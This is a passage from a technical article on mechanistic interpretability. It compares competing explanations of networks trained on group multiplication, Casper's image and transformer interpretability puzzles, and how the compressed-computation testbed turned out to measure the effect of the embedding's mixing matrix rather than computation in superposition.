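The other revised explanation concerns groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. One example is addition modulo *p*. Another is S*ₙ*, the set of all permutations, or rearrangements, of *n* objects. S₃ has six permutations and S₅ has 120. Unlike in addition, the order in which permutations are combined can change the result.

In the examples below, 231 stands for the permutation that sends object 1 to place 2, object 2 to place 3 and object 3 to place 1. The product *xy* means applying *y*, then *x*.

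Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to output *xy* when given two members *x* and *y* of a group. Their explanation uses representations, which assign a matrix to each member so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their product. For S₃, the group of permutations of three items, one can label the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3. Each permutation then moves the corners by a rotation or a reflection, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes.

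If *ρ*(*x*) is the matrix for *x*, the proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn *x* and *y* into *ρ*(*x*) and *ρ*(*y*).
2. The neurons multiply these matrices, which gives *ρ*(*xy*).
3. The output weights multiply the result by the inverse matrix of each candidate *z* and add up the diagonal entries. This sum, called the trace, is the candidate's logit.

If *z* is correct, the matrices cancel and leave the identity matrix, whose trace is 2 for the triangle. If *z* is wrong, they leave a reflection, whose trace is 0, or a rotation, whose trace is −1. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

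Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence. In their main S₅ network, the traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One was the sign, which is +1 if the permutation is made up of an even number of swaps and −1 if the number is odd. The other was the standard representation, the four-dimensional equivalent of the triangle. These two also accounted for almost all of the embeddings. The researchers recovered the matrices *ρ*(*xy*) from the neurons almost exactly. Removing the standard representation's *ρ*(*xy*) part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

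That part made up only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons concerned. A small component can therefore be essential, which is another reason not to infer a whole algorithm from a disc that explains 99% of the variance.

### The same networks explained with cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets.

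A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. In S₃, the permutations that leave object 3 in place form a subgroup, {123, 213}. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. Multiplying on the left gives three cosets, {123, 213}, {132, 312} and {231, 321}, and the permutations in each one send object 3 to the same place. Multiplying on the right gives cosets whose permutations send the same object to place 3.

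A network can use cosets to check single facts about the product. For example, *xy* sends 3 to 1 exactly when *y* sends 3 to the number that *x* sends to 1. Suppose a neuron assigns the values 2, 0 and −2 to the numbers 1, 2 and 3. It subtracts the value of the number to which *y* sends 3 from the value of the number that *x* sends to 1. If the result isn't zero, *xy* doesn't send 3 to 1. One ReLU neuron detects only positive results, so the network needs other neurons to detect negative ones. The network can identify the whole permutation by ruling out enough possibilities this way.

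Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅. When they removed the neurons that didn't concentrate on any coset, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the networks. They also tested the mechanism with interventions. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the neurons respond to whether two values cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value made the loss far smaller, which also fits because ReLU outputs zero for negative results and the absolute value doesn't.

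They could also explain why the earlier evidence had looked right. Functions that are constant on cosets also concentrate on a few representations, so finding those representations in the weights doesn't show that the network uses them as matrices. The logits don't show this either. In the triangle representation, the trace of a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. The trace in step 3 is therefore the number of objects that *xy* and *z* send to the same place, minus one, so a network that only counted these agreements would produce logits that match the traces perfectly.

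Recovering *ρ*(*xy*) from the neurons has a similar weakness. It shows that the neurons contain information about the product, but not that the network computed it by multiplying *ρ*(*x*) by *ρ*(*y*). Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign, where it only means multiplying values of +1 and −1.

### How the two explanations fit together

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that each earlier explanation described part of the structure. The matrices of a representation can shuffle a small set of vectors, as the matrices for a triangle's symmetries shuffle its three corners. Wu and colleagues call such a set a *ρ*-set, and found that neurons use the components of its vectors along one fixed direction.

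The values 2, 0 and −2 fit this description. They are the horizontal positions of the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on zero, with corners 1, 2 and 3 at 30°, 270° and 150°. A neuron with these values is constant on cosets because its value depends only on which corner a permutation moves to a given place. It is also a weighted sum of the entries of a representation matrix, because the matrix determines where the corners go. Wu and colleagues proved that a function has both properties only if it comes from a *ρ*-set in this way.

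Their circuit has one neuron, or several that act as one, for each pair of vectors in the *ρ*-set. For S₃ that makes nine neurons, one for each possible move of an object to a place. The neuron for the move *j* → *i* computes

ReLU(value of the number that *x* sends to *i* − value of the number to which *y* sends *j*).

When it fires, it lowers the logits of all candidates that make this move and raises the others by half as much.

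Take *x* = 231 and *y* = 213, whose product is 321. Three of the nine neurons fire: 1 → 2 with strength 2, 3 → 2 with strength 4, and 3 → 3 with strength 2. In suitable units, the six candidates then get these logits:

| Candidate | Moves that count against it | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 321 (correct) | none | 4 |
| 123 | 3 → 3 | −2 + 1 + 2 = 1 |
| 231 | 1 → 2 | −2 + 2 + 1 = 1 |
| 132 | 3 → 2 | −4 + 1 + 1 = −2 |
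| 312 | 3 → 2 | −4 + 1 + 1 = −2 |
| 213 | 1 → 2 and 3 → 3 | −2 − 2 + 2 = −2 |

Any other pair of inputs produces the same six logits, assigned to different candidates, and the correct candidate always gets 4. The matrix algorithm predicts the same symmetry, but Chughtai and colleagues did not fully explain how ReLU neurons would multiply the matrices. The *ρ*-set circuit specifies what each neuron does to produce the symmetry.

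The new account also explains a puzzling result from the first study, in which Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard representation of S₅ much more often than another representation of the same dimension. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest *ρ*-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

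### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues also showed that the interventions were weaker evidence for cosets than they had seemed. They repeated the interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no cosets that a network could use. Yet reversing one sign still reduced accuracy to 0%, reversing both left it at 99.7%, and taking the absolute value still lowered the loss.

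They therefore used a different test, from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The test uses an explanation of how a network works to prove that its accuracy is at least some figure. Running the network on every input always proves the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, but it takes a lot of computation. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof with a figure nearly as high.

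The proof can't assume that the explanation is correct, so it has to allow for the worst effect that anything left out of the explanation could have. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most harmful values possible.

They tried it on 151 one-layer transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend more to larger numbers, with each step up multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and then copy the number they attend to. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof, including these three:

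| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check the network's three main paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the structure found within the paths | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses fewer than five percentage points. The third loses much more because the weights contain small irregularities that the explanation doesn't cover. The irregularities hardly affect the real networks, but the proof has to treat them as if they all combine in the worst way. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to such proofs.

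Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S₅. For each network, a program built an idealised copy that followed the explanation exactly. It then calculated the right answer's lead in the copy and how much the real network's logits could differ from the copy's. If the lead was larger than the possible difference, the real network had to be right on that input. Because of the symmetry, the program could find the lead for all 14,400 inputs by running the copy once.

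| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| *ρ*-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| *ρ*-sets, the 55 networks that fit the explanation on inspection | 91.7% | not given separately |
| Cosets alone | 0% | not given |

The proof gave a figure near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest, for an average of 50.4%. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks actually didn't fit the explanation. In some, the neurons didn't share one fixed direction, and in others, some of the pairs of vectors were missing. The explanation also failed to fit 48% of the networks trained on S₄ and 78% of those trained on A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects.

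A high figure from a short proof is strong evidence because it shows that the real weights are close enough to the idealised circuit for the circuit to guarantee the answers. A low figure is harder to interpret. The 0% for cosets doesn't mean the networks lack cosets, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method of turning the coset explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. The times leave out the work of fitting the explanation to each network, which the researchers repeated several times before keeping the best result.

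### Disagreements about facts and about levels of description

Much of the dispute over groups was about how to describe the networks. All 100 of the S₅ networks have neurons that concentrate on single representations and on cosets, so both research teams had described real properties of the neurons. Even whether a network multiplies matrices depends partly on the level of description. Each neuron in the *ρ*-set circuit only subtracts one number from another and discards negative results. But the logits of the whole circuit depend only on a product of the matrices for the two inputs and the candidate, as they would if the network had multiplied matrices.

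The approximate Chinese remainder theorem also describes modular addition at a higher level than the Clock or the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues extend it to permutations, on the grounds that approximate cosets include exact ones, and conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for every group.

Other disagreements are about facts, such as whether the products from trainable attention contribute to a network's answers. One could find out by removing them and measuring the logits as well as the accuracy. Similarly, the 45 S₅ networks that don't fit the *ρ*-set explanation must combine their neurons in some other way, but nobody in these studies fully worked out how.

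A benchmark for circuit discovery scores components and connections, so its reference answer has to be correct at that level. A more abstract description doesn't settle these factual questions. For example, "approximate Chinese remainder theorem" may well be true of every modular addition network, but it doesn't specify whether the attention heads multiply.

Later analysis can therefore supply a reference answer for some trained networks, but only one network at a time. The 100 networks trained on S₅ had the same architecture, training data and settings, but the best available explanation fitted only 55 of them. A designer who reverse-engineered one of those 55 and used the same reference answer for all 100 would have mislabelled 45.

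## What happens when a network fits the labels but not the program that made them?

The networks that learned modular addition and permutations get essentially every answer right, so each must contain a reliable method for its task, but a network that gets only most answers right may not contain one. This problem arises in two puzzles that the AI researcher Stephen Casper published in February 2023, in which solvers had to recover the secret program behind each network's labels and explain how the network worked.

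Casper thought interpretability researchers too often chose networks and tasks that suited their methods, so he wanted puzzles that the solvers had not picked. He knew that neither network reproduced its program perfectly and left them that way on purpose, because networks in real use don't tend to learn a neat program either. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the image puzzle early in May 2023 and the transformer puzzle, with a reservation, later that month.

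### The image puzzle

The program for the image puzzle compares each handwritten digit with one fixed picture of a 1. It adds up the differences between corresponding pixels, then labels the image 1 if the total is small or large and 0 if it is in between.

The trained classifier got 95.6% of the test images right. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn examined the 200 neurons in its last hidden layer and found that 48 respond to images resembling the picture, 31 respond to images resembling its negative, and 121 do nothing useful. The network outputs 1 if either active group fires strongly enough. When they swapped activations between images that their explanation treats as equivalent, 93% to 94% of the network's outputs stayed the same.

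The solvers wrote the labelling rule in a different form from Casper's. They multiplied each pixel *p* of the image by *q* − ½, where *q* is the matching pixel of the picture, and added up the products. The output is 0 if this sum falls in a middle range. The two rules are equivalent if the picture is pure black and white, because |*p* − *q*| = *q* − 2*p*(*q* − ½) whenever *q* is 0 or 1, so the total difference is a constant minus twice the solvers' sum. Casper accepted the answer, and *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* calls it a clear win for mechanistic interpretability.

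Casper regretted publishing the picture as a hint because it let another person find the program by trying out inputs, without analyzing the network's mechanism.

### The program behind the transformer puzzle

The inputs to the transformer puzzle are pairs of whole numbers, *x* and *y*, from 0 to 112. The program keeps a score that starts at 0:

1. If *x*² < 200√*y*, it adds 3.
2. If *y*² < 600√*x*, it subtracts 2.
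3. It raises *x* to the power 1.5, drops the fraction, divides by 8 and adds the remainder minus 5.
4. If *y* < 133 − *x* and the score is below −3, it adds 5.5.
5. The label is 0 if the score is negative and 1 otherwise.

On a grid with *x* down the side and *y* across the top, step 3 raises or lowers a whole row at once because it depends only on *x*. The remainder jumps irregularly from row to row, which produces unevenly spaced horizontal stripes. The three inequalities add two curved boundaries and a slanted one.

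In row 16, for example, 16 to the power 1.5 is 64, which leaves no remainder, so step 3 contributes −5.

| *y* | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Final score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | −2 | −5 | +5.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 to 48 | +3 | −2 | −5 | +5.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 49 to 112 | +3 | 0 | −5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Even a perfect set of labels would not determine this exact program. The score before step 4 is always a whole number, so adding 5 instead of 5.5 would leave every label unchanged.

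Casper trained a one-layer transformer with eight attention heads and 1,024 neurons on half of the 12,769 pairs. The network labelled about 97% of the other half correctly, and 98.6% of all pairs. It reproduced the stripes well, and its mistakes were near the curved boundaries.

### Two filters and an AND

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn saw no obvious pattern in the attention weights, so they fixed each head's weights at their average over all the pairs. The modified network still gave the correct label for 92.7% of pairs and the same answer as the original network for 92.9%. They took this as a sign that attention contributed little to computing the labels.

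Fixing attention makes the network much easier to describe, because the residual stream that reaches the MLP layer becomes the sum of a constant, a list of 128 numbers that depends only on *x*, and another that depends only on *y*. The solvers found that two directions in this stream already separated most of the 0s from the 1s, as was also true in the original network.

Each direction works as a filter that adds a number for *x* to a number for *y* and passes the pair if the sum is above a threshold. The network outputs 1 if the pair passes both filters, and the MLP layer computes this AND. Applying the thresholds to the stream reproduced 97.4% of the original network's outputs and 97.9% of the fixed-attention network's. When the solvers used the fixed-attention filters to predict the original network's outputs, 91.5% of the predictions matched.

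The two filters need four lists of 113 numbers, or 452 in total, for 12,769 labels. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had memorised its training labels in compressed form and filled in the missing pairs by interpolation. They found no sign of the program's equations. They argued that recovering the program from the weights would be intractable if the network had never learned it.

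### What the causal scrubbing percentages measure

The solvers used causal scrubbing to test the second half of their explanation, from the stream to the output. If the explanation is right, they should be able to replace certain activations with those from other inputs without affecting the output. Activations along every direction other than the two filters can come from any other input. A filter's value can come from any input on the same side of the threshold, and if a pair fails one filter, its value on the other shouldn't matter.

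| What the swaps replaced | Original network | Fixed-attention network |
|---|---|---|
| All but three directions | 99.3% | 92.6% |
| All but two directions | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| As above, plus filter values on the same side of the threshold | 94.1% | 89.1% |
| As above, plus either filter's value when the other fails | 94.1% | 88.8% |

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn describe these percentages in two incompatible ways. In their summary, they say they compare the outputs with those of the unmodified network. Next to the results, they say they compare the outputs with the program's labels, and that they expect the original network to score at most 98.6% on this measure. One result, 99.3%, is above that limit. For the fixed-attention network they give a limit of 92.9%, but that figure is its agreement with the original network. Its accuracy on the program's labels was 92.7%.

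The percentages therefore probably measure agreement with the original network's outputs, which makes the maximum for that network 100%. If so, it loses 5.9 percentage points under all the swaps, rather than the "around 4%" that the solvers report. The fixed-attention network loses 4.1 points.

Most of the explanation holds under either interpretation. The swaps that test the AND don't lower the original network's score any further. Reducing the stream to two directions lowers it by 2.9 points, but keeping a third direction shrinks that drop to 0.7, so the third direction carries some information that the two-filter explanation leaves out. Treating the filters as simply pass or fail lowers the score by another 3.0 points.

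### Colouring the grid row by row

Rick Goldstein analysed the same network after Casper had published the program. In *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, he argues that the network does contain a coherent algorithm, which can be seen by looking at the grid one row at a time.

Goldstein colours the label 1 red and the label 0 blue. Every row of the grid then follows one of six patterns: all red, all blue, red-blue, blue-red, red-blue-red or blue-red-blue. A procedure can reproduce every label from each row's pattern and the places where the colour changes, without using any of the program's equations. For example, row 111 is all blue. Row 30 changes from blue to red between 20 and 21, so the pair (30, 40) is red. Row 16 is red only from 2 to 48.

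Goldstein found four main kinds of neuron that could build these patterns. One kind pushes the right-hand part of a row towards red, another pushes the whole row towards red, and the other two push the left-hand or right-hand part towards blue. A row like 16 needs a push towards red across the whole row and stronger pushes towards blue at both ends. When he added up one neuron of each kind and set the rest of the MLP layer and the residual stream to zero, the sign of the total matched the original network's output for 98.7% of pairs.

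He chose those four neurons deliberately, so the result shows that four of the 1,024 are enough to reproduce most of the outputs, but not that the network depends on these four. The other strongly active neurons support his case, because he could sort all of them into the same four kinds and a small fifth group, which pushes the left-hand part of a row towards red.

When Goldstein also fixed every attention head except head 2, which attends to *y* more than the other heads do, the match with the original network rose from 92.9% to 97.1%. With heads 2 and 4 both free, it was 98.9%. Linear classifiers he fitted to the stream after attention recovered *x* every time but *y* only 78% of the time.

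His working explanation is that attention passes on *x* in full and *y* only roughly. The network would then have enough information to identify which pattern a row follows, but not exactly where its colour changes. This fits the errors, since the network makes none on rows of a single colour, some on rows with one change, and generally more on rows with two. It could also answer Casper's question of why the mistakes cluster at the curved boundaries. The training data probably contributes too, because half of the pairs are missing, so the labels often don't show exactly where a row changes colour.

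The stripes are easier to explain because the network can reproduce them by storing only what kind of row each value of *x* has, without calculating a power or a remainder.

As a further check, Goldstein (2023), in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, set the weights of a small transformer by hand to follow the row rules. With two attention heads, 26 neurons and a 30-dimensional residual stream, it reproduced the program's labels for every pair. He had to distinguish colour changes next to the edge of the grid from those next to another change, which his original hypothesis had not done. This shows that a transformer can compute the labels this way, but not that Casper's network does.

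A comparison of the two networks made Goldstein slightly less confident. A linear classifier could predict 85.2% of the trained network's outputs from the stream after attention, but only 75.5% of the hand-built network's. He then changed how the hand-built network combined *x* and *y*, which raised its figure to 84.0%. Networks with identical outputs can therefore easily differ at this point in the stream.

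### How far the two analyses really differ

The two accounts are more similar than they appear. With attention fixed, each neuron adds a number for *x*, a number for *y* and a constant, and fires if the total is positive. Within one row the number for *x* doesn't change, so the neuron fires wherever the number for *y* is high enough. If the numbers for *y* rise steadily from left to right, it fires everywhere to the right of some cutoff. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's filters have the same form and also give each row its own cutoffs.

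But if the numbers for *y* only rise or only fall, an AND of two such filters allows at most one red stretch per row. Casper's program makes row 44 red from 0 to 63, blue from 64 to 93 and red again from 94. To label that row correctly, a network needs something more, such as irregular numbers for *y* or a third direction. The two-filter account is therefore probably a good approximation that works less well on rows like this one.

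Neither analysis found the network carrying out the program's steps, though Goldstein found traces of the program's boundaries. In one neuron, the numbers for *x* and *y* roughly cancelled along the line *x* + *y* = 133, which is the boundary in step 4. But he already knew which line to look for, and worried that he might be overfitting.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's analysis and Goldstein's disagree most clearly about attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected variation in attention to be essentially noise that the rest of the network had learned to compensate for. Goldstein's results count against this, since two of the eight heads account for 6.0 of the 7.1 percentage points lost when attention is fixed in all eight. But his results don't show what those two heads compute, and the noise could be concentrated in them. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also predicted that a network trained with fixed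 attention could do almost as well, which would be useful to test.

Goldstein remarks that if his explanation is right and the earlier one is wrong, causal scrubbing failed to detect the error. It could not have detected an error in the account of attention, because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn swapped activations in the residual stream after attention had acted.

The other disagreement is whether to call the mechanism an algorithm. Casper distinguished interpolation from a coherent internal algorithm and thought this network had learned only to interpolate. Goldstein later suggested that the network could do both, using row rules as the algorithm and interpolation to place the cutoffs.

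### What counts as success

Casper had asked for the program, but nobody recovered it from the transformer. In *Takeaways* he writes that he could have refused to call the puzzle solved, since one of his main aims had been to show how hard such recovery is. He declared it solved with an asterisk because he found the explanation thorough and saw little room for improvement.

Casper still considered the missing program important. Some researchers hope for "microscope AI", which means training a network on data about a subject and then studying the network to learn about that subject. In this case the solvers understood the network well but learned almost nothing about the rule behind the data. Casper took this as evidence that networks often interpolate rather than discover programs, and that efforts to explain larger networks in detail would make limited progress.

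Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had already argued in their solution that failing to find the program was no loss, because they wanted to know what the network was doing and had worked out most of it. Casper agreed that it was no loss for mechanistic interpretability in general, but still called it a limitation. The solvers are right about the network. It had not learned the program, so no analysis of its mechanism could have found the program. They are less convincing when they add that knowing the program wouldn't help to predict the network's behaviour. The program predicts 98.6% of the network's outputs, compared with 97.4% for the thresholds on the two directions, although it can't predict any of the network's mistakes.

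Casper's conclusion about microscope AI holds for this network, but the puzzle did little to favor learning a program. Only 113 values of *x* exist, so storing a fact about each row works as well as learning the rule in step 3. The network can't take larger numbers as input, so we can't use them to tell the two solutions apart.

More recent work suggests the answer depends on how the network generalises. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers into a programming language whose operations mirror attention and MLP layers. They removed as much of each program as they could while still matching at least 90% of the transformer's answers. This often produced short, readable programs for transformers that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training, but it failed for those that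 couldn't. Some of the failures may be due to the method, which relies on an approximation that tends to hold for the transformers that generalise. Even so, the successes are evidence against a general claim that trained networks don't learn programs.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, found a similar contrast between written and trained weights. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, had written the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, each translated those weights back into code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. When the researchers trained networks on three new games, Astra could work out the board layout from the weights but mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a mole in Whac-A-Mole. The conditions weren't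 equal, because the models could analyse the Breakout weights with Python, while Astra had no tools for the new games.

### How a benchmark would have scored the solutions

If a benchmark had given marks only for recovering Casper's program, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have failed the transformer puzzle, even though their explanation correctly described most of the network's mechanism. The person who found the image program by trying out inputs would have passed the image puzzle without explaining any mechanism. Casper avoided both results by asking for a justified explanation as well as the program, and by judging the entries himself.

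Automatic scoring makes that kind of judgement harder. Alejandro Acelas later designed three transformer puzzles in which solvers submit a labelling function or a file of weights, and a website scores how accurately it labels a held-out test set. This method accepts any program that gives the right labels, so writing 5 instead of 5.5 wouldn't lower the score. But it can't show whether the program describes what happens inside the network. Scoring by agreement with the network's own outputs wouldn't solve this either. In Casper's transformer puzzle, the program that the network never learned would score 98.6%, ahead of the two filters at 97.4%.

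## How did a testbed for computation in superposition turn out to test something else?

Casper knew that his transformer had not learned the program behind its labels. The compressed computation model was built in 2025, and its designers misjudged the training target itself. They wanted a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, to test methods for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms.

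### Storing features and computing with them

A feature is a property of the input, such as one number in a list of 100. In superposition, a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of every other active (nonzero) feature, which does little harm if only a few are active at once.

Computation in superposition is more demanding, because the layer has to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand-designed example in which each ReLU neuron reads a random subset of on/off features and fires when at least two of them are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons that read both features in a pair indicates whether both are on. Such constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not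 that training finds them, so researchers also wanted a trained example.

### A network with 100 functions and 50 neurons

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* presented what looked like one. Its network takes 100 features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise has a random value between −1 and 1. The target for feature *i* is *x*ᵢ + ReLU(*x*ᵢ), and the network works in three steps:

1. A fixed random embedding gives each feature a direction of length 1 in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. The stream starts as the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.
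2. An MLP layer with 50 ReLU neurons reads the stream and adds an update to it.
3. Output *i* is the dot product of the stream with feature *i*'s direction.

Training changes only the MLP weights. The stream already carries *x*ᵢ, so it seems the MLP only has to supply the 100 ReLUs.

The designers compared the network with a naive solution that gives one neuron each to 50 of the features and ignores the rest. For an ignored feature, the MLP adds 0 where it should add ReLU(*x*). When the feature is active, *x* is uniform between −1 and 1, so the average squared error is ½ ∫ *x*² d*x* from 0 to 1, or 1/6. The other 50 features have no error, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.0833.

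The trained network had a lower loss than this and handled all 100 features about equally well. But a network that computes in superposition should rely heavily on few features being active at once, and the designers suspected that theirs relied on this less than expected. They couldn't settle the question, so they used a separate name, compressed computation. They still listed the network among those with known ground-truth mechanisms.

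### What counted as the right decomposition

The paper's method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The network should need only a few components for any one example, and each should be as simple as possible, meaning low rank. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction, and a rank-50 matrix is a sum of 50 such matrices.

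The designers expected APD to find 100 components, one per feature, each covering both the input and the output weights of the MLP. They gave it 130 because, during training, some components stop responding to any example. For each feature, APD found a component that used the same neurons as the trained network, but somewhat more weakly.

They also tested whether the components were separate. Ablating half of them barely changed the output if the components for the active features were kept, but the loss rose sharply if the ablated half included any of those. Some components also helped compute the output for another feature, so removing them sometimes caused large errors.

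*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a successor to APD, called SPD. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and learns to predict which pieces matter for each example. It then weakens the other pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. Like APD, SPD split the MLP's input weights into 100 pieces, one for each feature. But APD had split the output weights into about 100 components, while SPD found 50 pieces that tended to be active together whichever feature was present. Bushnaq and colleagues took these to be a single rank-50 component.

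They concluded that APD's split of the output weights was wrong and blamed a poorly chosen setting, the number of components that APD activates at a time. They also wrote that they had originally been unsure which answer was right. The reference answer for the output weights changed within five months. SPD's own result was a main reason for the change, so its agreement with the new answer doesn't count in SPD's favor.

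Some independent evidence supported the new answer. SPD's pieces matched the trained network's use of its neurons more closely than APD's components did, and they didn't mix in other features. When the researchers penalised active pieces too heavily, SPD also split the output weights into roughly one piece per feature, but it then reproduced the network's outputs less accurately.

### How the residual connection changes the target

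Bhagat and colleagues found that the MLP had a second job. Let **e**ᵢ be the direction of feature *i*. Before the MLP acts, the stream is the sum of *x*ⱼ**e**ⱼ over all features *j*. Its dot product with **e**ᵢ is

*x*ᵢ + Σ (**e**ᵢ · **e**ⱼ) *x*ⱼ, where the sum runs over all *j* other than *i*.

The designers wanted the stream to contribute *x*ᵢ alone. The rest is interference, since 100 random directions are never exactly perpendicular. The full target is *x*ᵢ + ReLU(*x*ᵢ), so subtracting what the stream already provides leaves the MLP's target:

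ReLU(*x*ᵢ) − Σ (**e**ᵢ · **e**ⱼ) *x*ⱼ.

In matrix form this is ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*, where *M* = *I* − *E*ᵀ*E* and the columns of *E* are the feature directions. The diagonal of *M* is zero because every direction has length 1, and every other entry is the negative of the overlap between two features. Bhagat and colleagues call *M* the mixing matrix because it mixes other features into each label. The original network is exactly equivalent to a plain MLP trained on ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*, so the loss is the same for both.

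With two features whose directions overlap by 0.1, the numbers are:

| Features | Stream before the MLP gives | Full target | MLP has to add | ReLUs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | (2, 0) | (1, −0.1) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, −0.1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | (2, 2) | (0.9, 0.9) | (1, 1) |

In the second row both ReLUs are zero, yet the MLP still has to cancel some interference.

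Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/√1000, or 0.03, but each active feature disturbs 99 other outputs. An MLP that ignored this interference would add about 99 × 0.001 × 1/3 = 0.033 to the loss per feature. The naive solution's loss of 0.0833 is therefore correct only when *M* = 0. Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge this and use 0.0833 on the mixed target only for comparison with the original paper.

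### How mixing can make the task easier

Interference can lower the loss, though one would expect it to raise it. Suppose there is one neuron for two features, only one feature is active at a time, and its value is 1 or −1. Suppose the two features' directions overlap by −0.1 (random directions overlap negatively about half of the time). The MLP's target is then (1, 0.1) when the features are (1, 0), and (0.1, 1) when they are (0, 1).

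The neuron can serve one feature and ignore the other, or it can fire for both and add the same amount to both outputs. The best versions of these two solutions have the following total squared errors over the four possible examples:

| What the neuron does | No mixing | Overlap of −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Serves one feature | 1 | 1.03 |
| Fires for both features | 1 | 0.83 |

Without mixing, the two solutions have the same loss. With mixing, the two targets become more alike, so one shared response fits both better. The shared neuron then has a lower loss than any single neuron could reach without mixing, but it responds the same way to both features, so it hasn't computed two separate functions. The real network is far more complicated, but this example shows why a loss below 0.0833 isn't enough to establish computation in superposition.

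### The evidence that the advantage comes from mixing

Bhagat and colleagues trained the plain MLP with different mixing matrices. It reproduced the original results with the matrix from a random embedding. A matrix of random numbers gave a similar advantage, and a random symmetric matrix matched the original results almost exactly. With *M* = 0, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs, where few features are active.

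They then varied the size of the random entries. The loss fell as the standard deviation rose from 0 to about 0.03, and rose again beyond that. If the network had been computing 100 ReLUs in superposition, more mixing should not have helped.

The best value is close to the typical overlap in the original network, which is also about 0.03. The designers had chosen 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the baseline at that width, and they attributed worse results in narrower streams to greater interference. They may have selected a width at which the amount of mixing happened to help. A wider stream would have tested whether interference only hurt performance, because widening makes the overlaps smaller. If it did, the network's advantage over the baseline should have grown, but the results with smaller mixing matrices suggest that it would have shrunk.

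The mixing might also have helped training find a good solution that no longer needed it. To test this, the researchers took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on clean labels. Its loss immediately returned to the naive level.

The weights also reflect the mixing matrix *M*. The neurons mostly read from and write to the 50 directions in which *M* has positive eigenvalues, meaning that *M* scales them without reversing them. Multiplying the MLP's output and input weights gives a matrix that preserves about 50 directions and greatly shrinks the rest. The product's entries also correlate with those of *M*.

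A finding by Bhagat and colleagues also explains the designers' doubt about sparsity. They found that networks learn one of two solutions, depending on how often each feature is active. When each feature was active at most about 5% of the time, the network spread its neurons over all the features. When each was active at least about 20% of the time, it gave about half of the features one neuron each and approximated the others with a constant offset. Both solutions beat the naive baseline on the kind of data they were trained on. The original paper had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, so the advantage over the baseline seemed to depend little on sparsity.

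The exact mechanism is still unknown. Bhagat and colleagues calculated MLP weights from *M* by splitting it into two factors, one without negative entries. These weights gave a lower loss than the naive baseline for a range of noise levels, but they gave a higher loss than the trained network's weights and were less sparse. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars. This matters more for the exact value of the best noise level than for the main conclusion, which several different experiments support.

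### A repaired version

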